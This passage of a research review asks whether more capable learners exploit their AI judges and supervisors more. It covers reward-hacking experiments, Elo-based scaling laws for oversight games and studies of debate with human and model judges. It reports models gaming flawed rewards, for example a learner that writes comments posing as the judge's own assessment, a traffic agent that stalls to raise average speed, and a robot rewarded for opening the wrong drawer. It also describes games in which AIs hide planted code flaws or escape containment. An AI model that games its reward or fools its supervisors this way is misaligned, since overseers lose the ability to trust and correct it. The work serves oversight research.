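| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but this is weak evidence of how good the overseers were, because λ would rise to compensate for bad ones. Choosing the thorough solution for a random 9% of problems and the quickest for the rest would also have kept the share of chosen solutions with a planted hole to about 5%, while solving about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers raised the share solved by less than one percentage point above that. They seem to have helped more in a text-based game, where ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of points.

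The method replaces an open-ended question about trust with a harm rate that a developer can choose, but someone has to measure the harm after each decision. It can tolerate some delay and random error in those measurements. For the bridge, though, the evidence might take years to appear, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. An official who approves 20 bridges can't accept one collapse, even if that meets the target rate.

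## Does a more capable learner exploit its supervisor more?

A developer whose judge works well this year may want to use it again next year, when the model in training will be more capable. Whether that is safe depends on what makes a learner exploit its judge's errors. One hypothesis is that exploitation depends on the capability gap, so it gets worse as the learner pulls ahead of the judge. The other is that it depends on how good the judge is in itself, because learners of any ability will end up exploiting the errors the judge makes. A rough formula covers both:

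exploitation = a + b × learner's ability − c × judge's ability

Both hypotheses imply that c is positive, meaning that a better judge is exploited less. They differ on b, which equals c if only the gap matters and is 0 if only the judge matters. But b could also be negative, since a more capable learner can earn more of its reward honestly and may better understand what its supervisor wants.

If the steering module stays fixed while the learner grows, the last term stays constant, and the change in exploitation depends on b. If b is 0, designers can test the module on a small learner and expect a large one to exploit it about as much. If b equals c, a gain in the learner's ability increases exploitation as much as an equal loss in the module's ability, so a test on a small learner will understate how much a large one exploits the module. The formula is only approximate, because ability isn't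 a single number and exploitation can jump suddenly.

Many researchers assume that b is positive. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sets out to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". (Reward hacking is the usual name for exploiting a flawed reward.) It argues that a reward squeezes many human values into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training pushes the learner towards whichever is easier to produce. This explains why judges have errors to exploit, but it doesn't show that b is positive, because a more capable learner may also find valid proofs easier to produce.

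### Wrong rewards in simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of ability directly. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these, they wrote nine reward functions that differed from the true goal. The rewards were fixed code, so the setup is closer to a simple steering module than most later experiments with AI judges are. The researchers varied the agents' ability, mainly by making their neural networks up to thousands of times larger.

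In one traffic task, the true goal is short journeys but the reward is average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on a motorway at 60 miles an hour and the agent's car is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 55, the average is 55. If it stops permanently on the slip road, the others stay at 60 and the average is 19 × 60 / 20 = 57. Small networks learned to join the traffic, but larger ones learned to stop.

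The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions and point out that a developer watching the trend in smaller networks would get little warning. They also found that some agents did worse on the true goal when they had longer training, finer control over their actions or better information.

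However, two of the five failures are debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before people see a crisis. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin than they saved on emergency visits, and the true reward was based on cost. Many people would prefer the larger network in both cases. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving without shooting did no harm as networks grew, because the networks that flew better also passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

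So b was positive for only some of the fixed rewards. The agents were tiny by today's standards, but the motorway example shows that a slightly larger learner can easily find a strategy that a smaller one can't.

### Curves for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model trains against a flawed reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true score. They had it label pairs of answers, then used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized the learner's answers against a proxy and tracked the true score.

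They measured how far the learner had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting version. If the learner simply generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

The true score starts at 0. In both formulas, α represents how much real improvement the proxy delivers as the learner moves away from its starting point, and β represents how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that improvement. The two methods have their own values of α and β. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

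| Method | Distance at the peak | True score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of n answers | α / 2β | α² / 4β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β × distance at the peak |

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of n answers raises the true score until it peaks at 1 when d = 2, or n of about 150. By d = 4 the true score has lost all of that gain, although the proxy score has kept rising. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height.

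β decreased smoothly enough to predict as proxies got larger. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from having fewer errors that the learner could exploit. This is good evidence that c in the rough formula is positive.

To estimate b, they compared a 1.2B learner with a 6B one. They had expected the larger learner to over-optimise faster, but against the same proxy, both learners' true scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same too. The larger learner gained less, but only because it started with better answers. The result held with both a very small proxy and a 3B one, which suggests that b is near 0, though two learner sizes are too few to show much of a trend.

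*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models rely more on simple cues such as answer length. For crude errors like a preference for long answers, b may therefore be negative.

Gao and colleagues warned against extending their curves to more capable systems. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

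### A stronger learner with a weaker judge

By 2026, researchers could test a learner that looked for ways to manipulate its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap hypothesis clearly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the learner). At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge read each solution eight times without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the solution. The judge itself solved about two-thirds of similar problems. The learner started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

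With this judge alone, the learner's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a reward based on the correct answers, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The learner had learned to write comments in its solutions that posed as the judge's assessment. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

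Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, recovering 45% of the difference between the two rewards. Accuracy then stayed near that peak. This supports the case for debate, but the critic also exploited the judge when there was no word limit, winning nearly every debate by writing at length.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The learner exploited the weakened judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the learner reply to the critic helped more.

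This experiment shows that c is positive, but it can't distinguish the hypotheses, because weakening the judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap. Looking within a single run doesn't help either, because as the learner improved and the gap grew, the learner had also had more time to find the judge's errors.

A side experiment helps explain why exploitation spreads easily. When the learner was trained on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill generalised much less well to new problems, but its ability to please the judge suffered less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a learner can exploit the same judge error on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the learner could pick up a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool and use it everywhere.

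In their team's blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something else prevents it. On this view, a better module only delays the exploitation. A rule that detects checkmate is an exception, but a module that has to recognise honesty or kindness probably isn't.

### Wang's test of the two hypotheses

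*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison because it varies both the learner and the judge. The learners were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 school mathematics test problems before training with a judge. The judges came from several model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which gave twelve pairings of learner and judge. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and the learner's reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was right.

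To measure exploitation, Wang first set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions. The "fooled fraction" is then

(share of wrong solutions accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

With the 0.5B learner, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong solutions at first and 47% late in training, so the fooled fraction is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 37%.

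Training made the solutions more convincing to the judge but not much more correct. The judge accepted more solutions to the test problems in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. With a 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the 0.5B learner's solutions rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 1B OLMo-2 judge accepted practically everything, and accuracy fell to 2%.

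The accepted errors were usually ordinary. In one problem, the 1.5B learner correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but it added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution.

Accuracy on the training problems rose at first in eleven of the twelve pairings. Wang checked four of these and found that the learners were mostly just giving their most likely answers more consistently than before. To test whether the training method was at fault, he also trained both learners with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B learner then improved by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it had not progressed. The 0.5B learner gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much in such short training under any reward.

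#### What predicted exploitation

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Better judges had lower fooled fractions late in training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings, where −1 would mean that the better judge always had the lower fooled fraction. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better. But size was a poor guide across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had final fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85% against the same learner.

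Before running most of the experiments, Wang picked two comparisons to test the gap hypothesis. In each, one judge had a larger lead over its learner than the other did, so the hypothesis predicts that this judge would resist exploitation at least as long.

| Learner and judge | Judge's size relative to learner | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 50% | Late fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
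| 0.5B with Qwen 3B | 6.3 times | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B with Qwen 7B | 4.9 times | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B with Qwen 1.5B | 3.1 times | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B with Qwen 3B | 2.0 times | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

The top two rows form one comparison and the bottom two form another. In both, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner. That judge was also the weaker one, as we would expect under the judge hypothesis.

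For a fixed steering module, it is more informative to keep the judge the same and change the learner. Four judges trained both learners:

| Judge | Fooled fraction with the 0.5B learner | Fooled fraction with the 1.5B learner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen 3B | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen 7B | 37% | 41% |
| Llama 3B | 83% | 80% |

Tripling the learner's size didn't clearly increase exploitation under any of these judges. The small rise under the 7B judge disappears after correcting for right answers that the scoring program misread as wrong. The 1.5B learner reached a fooled fraction of 50% sooner under that judge, but the two learners reached 30% about equally fast.

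Wang cautions that, with twelve pairings that share learners and judges, he can't formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. Part of the problem is that he measures the gap by subtracting the learner's starting ability from the judge's quality. With only two learners, the result largely tracks the judge's quality. He also ran each pairing only two to four times, on one task, and the judges answered without reasoning first.

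The most serious limitation is that no judge was clearly weaker than its learner. The smallest judge had 0.6 billion parameters and supervised the 1.5B learner, but it came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the learner's 61%. Its late fooled fraction was 98%, against 97% for the 1.5B judge, and with both so close to 100%, an effect would have been hard to detect. Wang's results are therefore evidence against the gap hypothesis when the judge is more capable than the learner, but they provide little evidence about a judge that is much less capable, which is the case people worry about.

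### Larger learners under the same judge

Other experiments have compared learners of different sizes under the same judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular points in training, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the learner had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. When a much better judge graded the 7B learner, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

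This again suggests that c is positive and b is close to 0, over a wider range of sizes than Wang's. But using a better judge had limits. When strong judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the model as it was before training, because training had made its answers more complete but less accurate and concise. The judge used in training had applied the list correctly, but the list didn't ask for accuracy or concision.

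A judge's accuracy before training can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a learner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained learners to write stories and used a larger reference judge's ratings as a proxy for true quality. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but they usually produced worse writers. With a 4B judge that reasoned, a 4B learner's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, whereas with a 4B judge that gave only a verdict, it peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

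Quality can rise and then fall during training, so the point at which researchers compare learners can affect the result. A larger learner that goes through both phases in fewer steps may look worse than a smaller one after the same number of steps, even if it exploits the judge no more overall. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing learners at the same distance from their starting points.

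Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests they could see and scored them on others they couldn't. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. Every model scored lower on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less, which would make b negative. But these models differ in training as well as ability, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. It cites two related models, one that exploited a benchmark in 0.6% of cases and another, given extra reinforcement learning, that did so in 13.9%.

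#### Finding the error in the first place

Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs often enough to earn rewards, so a learner can't exploit an error it never comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge built to accept any answer that lacks the usual box around the final result. One learner left out the box in only 5 of 76,800 attempts and didn't learn to exploit the judge. In another run, the learner exploited the judge after about 300 accepted examples.

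This may explain why b looks like 0 in some experiments and clearly positive in others. Wang's learners made fluent mistakes from the start, so learners of both sizes had nothing to discover. The Gemini model posed as the judge, a strategy that a weak learner might never try. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* doesn't test this idea about ability, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some support. In its environment, visible exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, along with measurable signs that the model had learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. This resembles the jumps Pan and colleagues found.

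### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The formula at the start treats a judge's ability as one number, which can be misleading, as a robot experiment shows. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instructions. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's report of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

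The result also held on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's report.

Robometer had an AUC of 0.85 beforehand for telling successes from failures, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise. Its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, barely better than chance.

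Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that limits how far the learner moves:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k measures how hard training pushes. When k is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to score higher than success. A simplified calculation gives every attempt the average score for its type and sets k = 2:

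| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Calculated | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes picked up from one of two positions. The robot's wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, and fell from 18% to 0% when the two cubes were swapped. The judge and the training method were the same in both cases, so neither a single score for the judge nor the capability gap would have predicted the difference.

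The rule also suggests when greater ability would help. Suppose a robot already opened the right drawer 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, with the scores in the table. Its average score would be about 0.64, so training would slowly remove wrong-drawer attempts, which score 0.61. But in a second version of the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures 0.70 and successes 0.63. There, even a highly skilled robot would score higher by opening the wrong drawer. The sign of b can therefore depend on whether the judge scores the failures it misjudges above or below honest success.

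Designers can check whether a learner is likely to exploit its supervisor by scoring a few hundred of the learner's own attempts before training, provided someone can label what happened in each. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, but it may miss strategies that the learner discovers only later.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

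To estimate b and c separately, researchers would have to vary the learner and the judge independently and include judges that are clearly weaker than their learners. Suppose they had three judges with abilities 1, 2 and 3 on some common scale, and three learners with abilities 2, 3 and 4. The learner's lead in each pairing would be:

| | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
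| **Judge 2** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Judge 3** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If only the gap matters, the three pairings with a lead of 1 should show the same amount of exploitation. If only the judge matters, exploitation should be constant along each row. A sudden rise towards the right of a row would suggest that a learner had become able to find a new kind of exploit.

Researchers could put judges and learners on a common scale by having them solve the same problems, which Wang did for only two judges. They would also have to measure how well each judge scores the learners' own attempts, since solving problems and spotting convincing mistakes are different skills. Judge size can't substitute for these measurements. When *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, one with 20 billion parameters was easier to fool than several much smaller ones.

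Each learner would need a second training run with the true reward, to show what it could have learned from a perfect judge. The experiment would need to compare learners both after the same number of steps and at the same distance from their starting points, to show whether larger ones exploit the judge more or just learn faster. The problems would have to be hard enough that even the best learner often got them wrong, because a learner that solves nearly everything gives few wrong answers that the judge could accept as correct.

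## How large a capability gap can supervision bridge?

Measuring a capability gap requires a scale that covers both the supervisor and the learner. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow one from chess. They treat supervision as a game, which the supervisor wins by catching or containing a learner that is trying to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

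P(supervisor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − S)/400))

where S is the supervisor's rating and L is the learner's. Equal ratings give 50%. A supervisor that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9.1%, and one that is 400 points ahead wins ten in 11.

### General ability and skill at the task

A model can be capable in general and still supervise badly, so Engels and colleagues use two kinds of rating. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the ones they prefer. The task ratings come from having models play a particular supervision game against each other, and each model gets one rating as a supervisor and another as a learner.

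Engels and colleagues expect the task rating to follow a curve with a flat start, a rise and a ceiling:

| General rating g | Task rating |
|---|---|
| Below g₁ | Stays at its lowest level, because the model can barely play |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | Lowest level + α(g − g₁) |
| Above g₂ | Stays at its highest level, because better play is impossible |

The slope α is the number of task points a model gains for each extra point of general ability.

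They checked the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models often broke the rules, better ones improved steadily, and the best played perfectly. Once the first player knows this strategy, the second player's ability makes no difference. A supervisor with a similar strategy could handle a capability gap of any size, as the code that detects checkmate does.

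### Four supervision games

Engels and colleagues then fitted curves for four games that are more like real supervision. The last column gives their estimate of how often supervision succeeds when the learner's general rating is 400 points above the supervisor's.

| Game | Supervisor's job | How task ratings change with general ability | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The supervisor's rises, and the debaters' hardly changes | 51.7% |
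| Mafia | Work out which of six players has a secret hostile role | Both rise, the supervisor's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has planted in a program | Both rise, the learner's faster but from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | Both rise, the supervisor's faster | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that success falls close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off near 50%.

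The learner's steep slope in Backdoor Code has a fairly reassuring explanation. More capable models more often planted a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape the supervisor than those of less capable models.

### Splitting the gap into steps

The success rates in the table already account for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. No supervisor faces the whole gap, but every step has to succeed.

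If both slopes are 1, the chance that a chain of n equal steps succeeds is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

where G is the whole gap in general ability and A is the advantage that the task gives a supervisor over a learner of the same general ability. For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | Equal footing (A = 0) | Task favours the supervisor by 400 points (A = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
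| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If neither side has a built-in advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two equal steps leaves each supervisor 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of winning. The chance that both win is 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%. Smaller steps can't raise any supervisor's chance above 50%, so a longer chain makes it even less likely that all of them win.

If the task favours the supervisor by 400 points, each supervisor in a two-step chain is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. With four smaller steps, each supervisor wins about 85% of the time, but all four must win, so the chain succeeds only about 52% of the time.

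Splitting the gap therefore helps only when the task favours the supervisor by a large enough margin. At a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the supervisor's advantage, A, is more than about 174 points. At a gap of 800, an advantage of about 39 is enough. Chains are also more valuable for wide gaps. With A = 400 and a gap of 800, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time and a chain of four succeeds 33.3% of the time.

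When the supervisor's and learner's ratings rise at different rates, the supervisor's advantage changes along the chain. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the supervisor's rating rises faster, so later supervisors have a larger advantage than earlier ones and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the learner's rating rises faster. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps.

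None of these success rates would meet the safety standards of a dangerous industry. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Even if each chain had only a 5% chance of failing, and one failure meant losing control permanently, developers would more likely than not have lost control after 14 generations.

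### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation multiplies the steps' chances of success, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose each of two supervisors wins 76% of the time. The chain succeeds 76% of the time if a shared blind spot makes them always fail together, but only 52% of the time if they never fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors build up or shrink.

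The 400-point gap is also wider than any tested. The models' general ratings run from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the success rates depend on extending straight lines beyond the data. If a supervisor reached its ceiling before the learner did, the true rates would be lower.

Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because they reflect what voters like. Engels and colleagues suspect that some models earn high ratings by pleasing people.

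The researchers also used ordinary models, which developers usually train to be honest, and told them to act as adversaries. A model trained to get past its supervisor might get better at this much faster than these models did as its general ability grows. This matters most in debate, where the encouraging result depends on the debaters' ratings staying flat.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out another possible explanation for the debate result. Every judge got questions of the same difficulty, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. If so, their ratings would rise even if they ignored the debate, and the curve would be little guide to how a judge performs on questions beyond its knowledge.

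### People checking an unreliable model

Experiments with human supervisors avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided, which seemed to show that simple conversation could bridge a capability gap.

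Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Some participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted whatever the chatbot said on the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the 60 questions the person can't answer. Together they get 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right, more than either would alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the chatbot's answers. The advantage over the chatbot alone disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

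Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few participants would know, including contract law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, once before and once after discussing each question with a chatbot. The chatbot gave the right answer to exactly three of the four questions.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the chatbot got wrong.

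The questions a model gets wrong matter most for steering. A supervisor who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time, but rewards all of its mistakes.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

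| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and research | 53 on average per group | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggestions and research | 53 on average per group | 73% |
| Research only | 10 | 73% |

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. They suggest that confirming any of GPT-4's claims made people surer of its conclusion.

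The suggestions may have failed because they weren't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The group without GPT-4 was too small to support firm conclusions, but its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Its two worst scored 50% and 58%. A person's research skill may matter as much as their capability gap with the model.

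### Weak models as judges

Language models make cheaper judges than people, and researchers can choose how weak to make them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue about questions from nine datasets, with four models as judges. They compared debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

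Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Comparing debate with the judge's own unaided answers is a better test. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When everyone had the same information, the results on text questions were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
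|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

These models are now old, but the pattern suggests that debate works best at a moderate gap. A very weak judge can't make use of the arguments, and a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may also be poor because developers train models mostly to answer questions, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task.

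When the stronger model chose its own answer and acted as a single consultant, judges were about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding an opposing debater made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

#### A better critic and a judge who checks

More recent experiments suggest that the overall capability gap is the wrong thing to measure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The gain in the table is the improvement over having no critic, on a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

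| Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |

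The critic helped across the widest gap, where the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight. The last two pairs have almost identical gaps, but the critic helped in only one of them. (With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the last pair was 7.3 points.)

Elasky and colleagues find that success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. The first condition means that a capability gap can be useful. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed from the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

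In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. Five pairs aren't enough to establish a general rule, and the experiment didn't train a learner on the judges' verdicts.

#### People and models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave similar debates to human judges and weaker AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them.

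The human experiments involved 507 people. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, so answering again at random would have raised its score. Its percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

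When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals were also more accurate when they were confident. Across a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of answers met that threshold, so a supervisor who judged only those cases would be more reliable but would leave most of the work unjudged.

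Results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues think this fits the idea that debate works best at a moderate gap. But people probably face the widest gap, and they seemed to benefit. The researchers didn't vary the gap directly, and people differ from small language models in many other ways.

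Increasing the number of model judges, even from three to seven, didn't reliably help. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, while panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Identical judges tended to switch to the majority answer whether or not it was right. Chains of supervisors could have a similar problem, because models from one family are unlikely to fail independently.

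### Varying the supervisor and the learner separately

*FormalJudge* (2026) uses Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both judges and agents, which gives 16 pairings. For each size of agent, the judges examined 200 records of deceptive behaviour and 200 of honest behaviour. Ordinary model judges were less accurate with larger agents, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Unlike the mathematics experiments with a fixed judge, this experiment includes judges far smaller than the agents they assess. However, it measures only detection and does not test how a learner would behave after training against those judges.

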